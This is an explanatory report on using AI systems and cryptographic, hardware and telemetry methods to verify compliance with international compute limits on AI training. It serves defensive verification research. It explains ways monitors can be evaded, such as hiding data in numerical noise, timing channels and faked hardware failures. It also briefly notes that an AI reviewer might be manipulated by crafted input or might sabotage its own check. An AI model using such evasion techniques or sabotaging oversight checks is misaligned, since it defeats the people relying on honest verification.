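# Using Trustworthy AI Systems to Verify Compliance with International AI Agreements

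## What must be checked, and which jobs an AI system could do

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping it. Arms control treaties have long depended on it. Researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence, because governments may one day agree to limit, or at least disclose, the building of the most powerful AI systems. Several proposals would have AI systems do part of the checking. A verifying system is an AI system, limited to a defined task, whose output serves as evidence about compliance. The inspected party is the state or company being checked, and the verifying party is the state or international body that wants to know whether the inspected party is complying. In a treaty between two rivals, each state is both.

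An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn an input into an output. Training creates or changes a model by processing huge quantities of data and adjusting the weights step by step. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. Most of the specialised chips that do one can also do the other. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which have large power supplies, cooling equipment and fast links between the chips. Compute is the amount of arithmetic involved, counted in operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

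Most proposals for a treaty on AI development try to control compute rather than data or algorithms, mostly for physical reasons. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, large-scale development needs installations that outsiders can detect, engineers can measure compute in agreed units, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It stands in for the abilities of the finished model, which are what governments worry about. MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development halted, describes training compute as an imperfect proxy, but a useful one because the most capable models tend to be those with the largest training runs.

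### The reference rule and its scale

Suppose two rival states sign an agreement with a single rule. Each must declare every training run above 10^26 operations and let the other monitor it, and neither may carry out any other run of that size. A state may train as large a model as it likes, provided its rival knows. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, examines almost the same bargain between the United States and China and describes its benefit as reciprocal warning. A state that thought itself ahead and expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign. As of October 2026, no binding agreement of this kind is in force. Some jurisdictions have binding AI rules of their own, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) both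 treat treaties between states as a future prospect.

A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips about 29 days if they reached 40% of their peak speed. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip zeros in the data. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, about 989.5 trillion, according to a footnote to the datasheet. The 40% is an assumption that allows for the time chips in a real cluster spend waiting for memory and for one another. At that rate, 100,000 chips perform about 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second, and 10^26 operations take about 2.5 million seconds. The same calculation, with the same 40%, gives the following times for other cases.

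| H100 chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |

The reference run therefore needs a large industrial site if the developer wants to finish it quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s, or newer chips with the same total capacity, draw about 10 megawatts, which implies about 100 megawatts for 100,000. A developer who wanted to cheat could do the same run more slowly, on a tenth of the chips in under ten months, or spread it over several smaller sites.

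The choice of threshold affects how much must be monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty. At that level, 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run within a month, so the draft's monitoring starts at clusters of only 16 H100s. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same dangers.

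### Are the records true, are they complete, and is there another site?

Under the reference rule, each state would declare where its data centres are, how many chips they hold, and what workloads (computing jobs) the chips ran. The verifying party then has to find out three things, each corresponding to a different kind of cheating.

The verifying party must check whether the declared records are true. An operator might log a month of training as customer inference, or declare one training run and carry out another. To detect this, the verifying party can ask for telemetry, meaning measurements of chips at work such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. It can also ask the operator for a commitment at the time of each job. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record's content without revealing it, so that nobody can rewrite the log afterwards without detection.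 A further check is recomputation, in which the verifying party, or a machine that both sides trust, re-runs a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

The verifying party must check that the records are complete, because every entry in a log may be honest while the log leaves out a month. By the arithmetic above, a site with 100,000 H100s could make about twelve runs of the reference size in a year, so if 8% of its chip time is unexplained, there is room for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the remedy as compute accounting. The operator keeps a register that accounts for both busy and idle chips, the verifying party checks it, and the operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

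Checks at declared data centres cannot show whether undeclared sites exist. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assign much of this work to unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, which a state can use without its rival's help to check that the rival's declarations are correct and complete. Diplomats call these methods national technical means.

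The third question looks the hardest. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had located data centres housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Epoch could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, but that still leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times what the reference run needs. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. If it fails, inspectors see only the compute that states choose to show them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) studies the related problem of a ban on certain kinds of AI research and also ranks secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

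### Why states refuse inspection

A rival's inspectors could check declared sites with little technology if they were allowed to walk in and look at everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to this because the access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets the rival can exploit.

They build the argument as a model of two states. One may arm in secret. The other may respond with war or an arms race, or may offer concessions in return for restraint. Let τ be the probability that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm within one period, λ the probability that the attempt succeeds in that period, k its cost, and δ the weight that the states give to the next period relative to the present one. Let S be the total value that a deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and G what the cheat gains from success compared with being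 caught and punished. The arming state will keep its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain minus the cost. The left side is the largest reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everybody sees the new weapons or because monitoring catches it earlier. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is some minimum τ below which no deal can hold. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

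A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. As τ rises, the monitoring state gains more from breaking the deal and using what it has learned, and past some level it would prefer to do so. That level is a ceiling on τ, called the security requirement, and an agreement with inspections is possible only if the floor lies below it. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is the paper's most important result for AI verification because it implies that the problem to fix is the leaked information rather than the rival's untrustworthiness.

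Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit land and air forces, because that would have required inspectors. These two cases and the Cold War account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused, and other causes were certainly at work. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, for instance, talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention also failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls.

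The model allows for missed violations, where the monitoring state fails to flag prohibited activity, but not for false alarms, where it flags permitted activity. This gap matters for AI because real classifiers make both errors, so a state that follows the rule may be accused of breaking it.

Data centres fall between the easy and hard cases of arms control. They are large, draw a great deal of power and depend on a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to monitor. But in Coe and Vaynman's theory, how hard a case is depends on which other secrets sit in the same place, and the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. According to the War on the Rocks essay, a monitor checking a single declared run against a threshold could learn how fast a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises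 its work. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment from now on, so that later inspections are easier.

### Why anyone proposes AI for the work

Much of verification needs no AI. Inspectors can count chips, ordinary cryptography can compare fingerprints, and any suitable computer can re-run a computing job. Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective tools for detecting covert projects. The reason to use AI is that these methods handle some parts of verification badly.

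One difficulty is the volume of data. A monitor taking one power reading per chip per second would collect about 250 billion readings over the reference run. Ordinary statistical software can handle that many, but a large laboratory also produces code, experiment logs, training data and constant exchanges with its models, and no inspectorate could hire enough people to read them all.

Checking much of this material also takes judgement. A simple program can check whether a file matches its fingerprint, but it cannot easily tell whether code that its owner calls a test harness actually updates a model's weights. That requires understanding what the code does, which language models can now do to some extent.

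The most distinctive reason to use an AI system concerns Coe and Vaynman's ceiling. A human inspector who has read a rival's training code will remember it, but an AI system can read the code inside a sealed machine, release a one-word answer, and then have its memory erased. Arms controllers use the term information barrier for a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. An AI version would probably run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and can prove which code is running. Scher and Thiergart see great value in a mutually trusted AI that could check complex properties without leaking anything else, though they say this requires favourable developments in AI technology.

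A sealed reader can reduce how much any one inspection reveals, but it cannot guarantee that nothing leaks. The confidential computing features on recent chips provide such protected areas, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks they are unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. Even narrow answers can also leak information. The War on the Rocks essay points out that a long series of bare compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring records and power data. AI makes such inferences easier.

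### Four jobs

Of the four jobs researchers have proposed for AI, workload classification is the closest to ordinary engineering. A classifier takes telemetry and returns a label, such as training or inference, which the verifying party compares with the declared log. This helps check whether the log is true and, if the classifier covers every chip, whether it is complete. Scher and Thiergart doubt that non-invasive measurements such as power draw would suffice against a state trying to deceive the classifier. They are more hopeful about cases where inspectors get temporary access to code, because the classifier can then learn from correctly labelled examples of the site's own work.

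An AI system that reviews code, data and model traffic has more evidence to work with, but also more secrets it could leak. It reads the secret material and reports only whether it found a breach. Scher lists automated code review and inference monitoring among the best methods for organisations that have declared themselves. But he notes that the inspected party must prove that the review happens every time and covers the right code. The verifying party also needs assurance that nobody has used a cleverly written input to make the reviewer ignore its instructions, and that the reviewer is not sabotaging the check.

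The verifying party can search for hidden sites without the inspected party's cooperation. An AI system would look through satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and other intelligence for signs of an undeclared data centre, then give analysts a list of places to examine. The verifying party uses only information it has gathered itself, so nobody needs to protect the inspected party's secrets.

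The remaining job is weighing the evidence, which proposals most often leave to people. A suspicious power trace, a gap in a chip register and an unexplained building may each have an innocent explanation, so somebody has to judge what they show together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends following detection with an investigation before any enforcement. Harack and colleagues treat the role of human judgement as a political choice, in which states may accept automated checks alone or insist on human judgement whenever those checks give an ambiguous signal. An AI system could assemble the file and estimate how likely a violation is, without making the final decision.

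### Checking a treaty and obeying one

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a related proposal that is easy to confuse with these. A state would use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for its economic, military or intelligence work. The agents would follow their instructions loyally but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty. This is meant to make treaty commitments partly self-enforcing, so that states need less intrusive monitoring of one another.

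Suppose a government laboratory orders its software agent to start an undeclared run of 2 × 10^26 operations. A treaty-following agent would refuse, while a verifying system, which takes no orders from the laboratory, would examine the records and flag the run to the verifying party. The refusal binds only the agent that makes it, so the laboratory could turn to another agent or to its own engineers. Scher and Thiergart thought that making the systems of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements was probably feasible with a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable systems. MIRI adds that no current defence stops a determined attacker who has a model's weights from getting around such training. A state that deploys its own agents has their weights, so its rival would want proof that the agents in use are the treaty-following ones, which is also a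 verification problem.

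## Obtaining records that the inspected state cannot fake

A verifying system can evaluate only the records it receives. Suppose the operator of a declared data centre secretly trains a model for a month and sends the verifying party the power trace of an ordinary month of customer traffic. Even a perfect classifier would label that trace "inference" and miss the training run. An AI reviewer of training code has the same weakness if the operator gives it code that never ran. The verifying party therefore has to tie the records to what the chips did before any AI evaluates them.

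Most proposals combine commitments with recomputation. A device captures a trace of the chips' activity, the operator commits to records that explain the trace, and inspectors pick some of those records at random for a trusted machine to re-run.

### Capturing activity and fixing the record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme of this kind for rules on large training runs, and later researchers have built on it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a slice of them and updates it after every step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would pause the work at random moments and copy the slice to the operator's own storage. If the operator knew the schedule, it could load innocuous weights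 just before each copy. In Shavit's worked examples, each chip makes one copy every ten days on average.

The firmware also computes a hash of the slice, and this hash is the commitment. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short string, and the same input always gives the same string. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the input from the string or find a second input that gives the same string.

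Ordinary checksums are not good enough for this. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of bench tests by a hardware engineering firm, includes an example in which someone changes a transfer of 1,000 to 9,000 and alters a few bytes of padding to keep the checksum the same. The hash must also be long enough. On a link carrying 595 million packets a second, two different packets would share a 64-bit hash by chance after about nine seconds on average, compared with more than a thousand years for a 128-bit hash.

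A matching hash shows that the operator has not changed the record since making it, but not that the record was true in the first place. Shavit therefore requires the operator to keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in the order of use, the settings, and the checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The data and settings almost entirely determine the millions of numbers in a slice, so a false transcript would somehow have to lead to the slice that the chip has already fingerprinted.

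Committing to a whole training run is an older idea. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks (2020)* describes a trainer who hashes everything that specifies the run, arranges the hashes in a tree where each hash summarises the ones below it, and signs the hash at the top. The verifier can later ask for any part of the specification, and the trainer reveals it with the few hashes needed to check it against the signature.

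### Checking a random sample

Re-running everything would be the simplest check. A government that did so, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, would spend as much on compute for its audits as all the developers spend on training. The schemes rely on samples instead. Suppose the verifying party checks each segment of declared work with probability s, and k segments are false. It misses any one false segment with probability 1 − s and misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^k, so its chance of catching at least one is

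P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 300 segments are false and the verifier checks a random 1% of all segments, the chance that it checks at least one false segment is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). The chance falls to 26% with 30 false segments and 1% with one.

Random checks usually miss a small lie, but an operator hiding a whole forbidden run has to falsify many records. The reference run of 10^26 operations uses about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of peak speed. If each record covers 1,000 chip-hours, about 70,000 records would be false, and a verifying party that checked one record in 10,000 would catch at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a similar calculation based on the number of checks. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with 96% probability, however many records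 there are.

These figures assume that the operator commits to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will pick, and that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If recomputing exposes only half of the false segments checked, the 95% above drops to 78%. The formula also doesn't account for work missing from the records.

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a 95% chance of detection can deter a treaty partner, though it would be poor protection against an attacker who could simply try again. A state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply has to stay hidden every time, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Cankaya, a MIRI researcher and the first author of *Fingerprinting*, takes this argument from the cryptographers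 Aumann and Lindell.

Shavit proposes sampling chips as well as records. Inspectors visit a randomly chosen chip, or have the operator send it to a neutral site, then check its serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit calculates that a reference run spread over a whole year needs about 3,200 H100s, assuming the chips work at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.2% chance of being in the run, and a chip in the run has a 95% chance of having saved a copy in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3% chance of exposing the run, and about 75 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching it. Catching a run is much harder when the run is smaller or the stockpile is larger. To catch runs of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that 232,000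 inspections a year are needed. That would occupy about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had in 2021.

Shavit guarantees detection only for training runs of at least twice the threshold. A copy of the weights saved before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there, and a run that ends just past the threshold leaves very few incriminating copies. He therefore proposes setting the inspectors' threshold at half the legal one.

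### Recomputing work that never repeats exactly

The 2020 scheme treats training as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same weights. On a large cluster they usually do not, because chips round their numbers and rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and over a long run the differences grow until two honest runs with the same inputs end with visibly different weights.

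Choi and colleagues deal with this by re-running short segments and accepting a near match, a test they take from earlier research on how developers can prove that they trained a model. Let W₀ and W₁ be the checkpoints that the operator reports at the start and end of a segment, and Ŵ the end point that the verifying party gets when it repeats the work. The segment passes if

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) < ε

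The numerator is the distance between the two end points, and the denominator is the average distance that training moved the weights. A small ε causes false alarms and a large one lets violations through. Choi and colleagues suggest choosing ε by running the declared segment several times and measuring how far apart the honest repetitions end up.

The test takes a lot of computation, so the verifying party can apply it to only a few segments. An operator might therefore invent the rest of the history, or search for a second set of data that leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues make this search hard by deriving the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data completely changes both.

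The verifying party can test for invented checkpoints because a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. The party takes a small sample from each segment of the training data, measures the model's error on it at the neighbouring checkpoints, and compares this with the error on data that the trainer held back. If the checkpoints are genuine, the model's advantage on the sample peaks immediately after it trains on that segment. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments that are re-run.

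In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these tests exposed a history spliced from two different runs, a history with interpolated checkpoints, and segments where the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the declared data. Undeclared extra data was harder to detect, because the verifying party cannot test a model's memory of data it does not have. Re-running the affected segment revealed the extra data, even for a 5% addition from another source. But the verifying party has to choose the right segment to re-run, and Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

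The GPT-2 run had 124 million weights and processed about 8.8 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it used about 15 million times less computation than the reference run. Encouragingly, further tests on public checkpoints of up to a billion weights showed the memory effect getting stronger with size, although it weakened towards the end of training. More seriously, the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, because the trainer cannot commit in advance to data that does not exist yet. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in their strongest models, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

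Another option is to remove the numerical noise. *Fingerprinting* cites recent work in which inference repeats bit for bit if the hardware, the low-level code and the batch (the group of requests that a chip processes together) stay the same. It also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published code whose results do not depend on the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. If an operator logged these conditions, the verifying party could demand an exact match. That would help with inference, but the training schemes of Shavit and of Choi and colleagues still depend on a tolerance.

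### Fingerprinting all the traffic

Shavit's method needs cooperative firmware in every chip. *Fingerprinting* starts from the observation that secret work is of little use to an operator unless its results leave the building. The paper specifies a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every data link between a cluster and the outside world and hash all the data that passes through. The device is designed for a site that answers customers' requests. It is meant to stop the results of hidden computing from getting out unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent the computing itself.

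When a data packet arrives, the device first overwrites the header fields that the sender can fill freely, such as port numbers, with random values, because an operator could use those fields to send hidden messages. A single party that chose these values could also hide messages in them, so each side commits to its own random numbers before seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. They do this in bulk beforehand to avoid slowing the traffic. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message as well.

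It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifying party, over a separate fibre. A passive optical splitter on that fibre divides the light without processing it, giving the operator an identical copy. The operator can compute the expected hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. Each processor belongs to one side, and the other side can watch its output, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made. Both sides do have to trust the optical parts, which inspectors can examine.

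Months later the verifying party may pick a hash and challenge it. The operator looks up the requests and answers behind it and sends them to a sealed facility, which replays the work and checks that it produces the same hash. After enough successful challenges, the verifying party can conclude that the declared work kept the cluster busy and left no capacity for a hidden job.

For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the operator would store at most about 1,260 petabytes of plain records a year, and the verifying party about 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the price of such a site. Both storage volumes are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. Single-token packets would also be unsafe for the operator. A vocabulary has only about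 200,000 tokens, so the verifying party could hash every possible packet in advance and look up each packet's contents from its hash. The paper calculates that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and recommends packing at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

No one had tested the complete device when the paper appeared. Its largest leak comes from the numerical noise described above. If the sealed facility has to tolerate small deviations, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token it sends out. Across 200,000 chips at full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Running every chip at full output for customers would leave none for a secret training run, but if half the chips did the training, the other half could still export the model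 in under five days. The operator could also signal by faking hardware failures, but by the paper's estimate this would carry only about a thousand bits a day. The proposed remedies for the larger leak include exact replay and a filter that adds just enough noise to drown out the hidden signal.

The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden radio links and signals sent through the power lines, even though the inspected party owns the building. The gateway device does not limit secret messages going in. Because the device monitors only the outer links, the paper calls for separate checks on how much computing the chips did, for instance through further taps on the traffic between them.

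### What engineers have built

Amodo's bench tests give an idea of how hard the hashing step is. The firm connected a server with a 32-core processor to a link running at 400 gigabits a second, a speed common in today's AI data centres. Two families of hashing algorithm kept up with the traffic when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none of the algorithms tested did at 512 bytes or below. A specialised NVIDIA network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second because the data had to cross its memory twice.

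These results are promising for *Fingerprinting*, though problems remain. The cluster in its storage estimate would send out about 320 gigabits a second, which fits on one such link, but in packets of about 200 bytes, the size at which Amodo's server fell behind. Sending ten tokens at a time would cut the number of packets to a tenth. A harder problem is that the fast algorithms, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key. Without the key, the operator cannot recompute the hashes to confirm that they carry no other information, but sharing it with the operator would weaken the protection against forgery, since neither function is meant to resist someone who knows the key. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept pace only with packets of 9,000 bytes. *Fingerprinting* proposes a different keyless function, SHA-3, on reprogrammable chips, and calculates that about 13% of one mid-range chip could process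 410 gigabits a second. Amodo plans to try such chips next.

Larger pilots are under way. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, using a method called DiFR that checks a model's outputs despite numerical noise. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers with eight H100s each. The institute that hosts it runs the attacks, Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the results are to be public even if the defences fail. The trial's 16 chips are far fewer than 100,000, but an independent team will deliberately attack the system, which has not yet happened to the paper designs.

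### Measuring on the chip or outside it

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare the places where a verifying party could take measurements. They think that features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they are closest to the computation. But the verifying party would have to trust the chip's designer, factory and firmware. Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, so he wants inspectors to check for damage afterwards. If the chipmaker is working with the operator, there may be no damage to find. Older chips also lack the necessary security features. Shavit has no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he exempts some chips and offers guarantees only about what the monitored ones did.

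Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100 chips already count their own operations. Using those counters would be the cheapest on-chip method but, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against a hostile state, because they were designed for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interface can access them. Purpose-built meters would be stronger. One proposed meter would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but Ansari found no working prototype and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips have the feature.

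Network taps avoid the wait because, as Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, they can go into any existing AI data centre. Each side can build its own tap, so neither government has to accept a rival's chips. The taps require physical control of the site, which in Cankaya's system overview includes continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals, and random inspections of the equipment. Baker and colleagues add power meters and similar sensors, which would estimate a site's total computing so that the verifying party can check whether the declared work adds up to that total.

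| Method | What the verifying party must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chip counters | The chipmaker, and firmware within the operator's reach | Lowest | Available now, weak against a hostile state |
| New on-chip meters or logs | The chip's design, factory and secret keys | Little chip area, but old chips may need replacing | No prototype in Ansari's review; years from wide use |
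| Network taps | Its own tap, simple optical parts and the site's guards | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Parts on sale, pilots under way |
| Power meters and similar sensors | The sensors, and a model that converts power into compute | Sensors plus a separate cluster for checks | Unsolved technical problems, according to Baker and colleagues |

Wherever the measurement happens, the computation must be re-run somewhere that both sides trust. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, which would act as an information barrier. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya tries to reduce the amount of hardware both sides must trust by letting fast, untrusted hardware do most of the re-running while small, simple devices, some built by each side, compare the results and control what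 information leaves. The cluster also needs hardware that can reproduce the original work, which may be impossible to obtain if the operator uses its own secret chip design. In that case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could repeat a suspect segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifying party could then choose among these checkpoints and narrow down the segment until what remains is small enough for it to re-run.

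## Classifying workloads from chip telemetry

A workload classifier uses only chip telemetry, so unlike recomputation, it does not need the operator's code or a machine that both sides trust. Cloud providers already offer similar tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start chip monitoring by distinguishing training from inference. The accuracy figures below hold only if the telemetry has not been falsified.

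### Why training leaves a different trace

A language model processes text in forward passes, which run the text through the model's layers to predict the next token. Inference uses only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this difference as a physical constraint that no operator can avoid.

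The constraint is loose because an operator can triple a chip's inference work without changing its power draw. To use the energy ratio, the verifying party would also need to know how many tokens the chip processed. Snapshots of other quantities can similarly fail to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves from memory, for 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100. For 101 of them, the value was within the range typical of training. Classifiers therefore depend heavily on how the readings change over time.

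The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training in a chip's power trace. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200. They expect the chip to draw less power during the update because it is waiting for weights to move in and out of memory. They recorded a training cycle of 1.24 seconds for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, so a five-second trace contains about four cycles. Each cycle has a fairly level stretch for the forward and backward passes, followed by a short, deep dip for the update. When the same model runs inference, the trace shows repeated forward passes without the dip.

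### From readings to a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses counters that NVIDIA chips already keep and that software can read without slowing the workload. Once a second it records nine values: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. A profiling tool would give much more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari cite a study in which profiling added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

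The software divides the readings into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds. It calculates 166 features from the 270 numbers in each window. Many are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each signal. Others describe the chip's behavior over the window, including how closely its power draw matches that of a few seconds earlier, whether memory use is climbing, and what fraction of the time the chip is idle.

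The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount. The trees are fit to windows with known labels, and their combined outputs give a probability for each label. One forest uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. A second forest then separates the AI windows into training and inference, without using absolute levels of power or memory. Leaving those out helps the classifier work on unfamiliar chips and stops an operator from fooling it just by running a chip at the power level of a different model.

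The verifying party chooses the probability at which the system raises an alarm. A treaty inspector would probably set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers would set it higher.

In a large cluster, traffic between chips provides further evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three likely signs of frontier training: the number of chips working together, steady use near their peak speed, and the communication patterns from splitting a model across chips.

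### What the tests found

Early work on these classifiers served purposes other than verifying treaties. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was meant to help computing centres match their hardware to their users' needs. The team ran 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster, labelled each by which of 26 neural network designs it was training, and published the sensor readings. Their best classifier took one minute of data from seven sensors, reduced the 3,780 numbers to 28 that describe how the sensors vary together, and fed those to a random forest. It identified the right design for 93% of samples from the middle of a job but only 82% of samples from the first minute, probably because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

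The researchers ran all of those jobs themselves, and all were training, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier can tell training from inference or how it would perform against a user trying to deceive it. The same caution applies to Ansari's 95% figure for identifying AI training. It comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, which cites classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures. The MIT data also covers ten architectures, so those classifiers had probably learned to tell one kind of training from another. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that the findings may not carry over to frontier workloads in commercial data centres.

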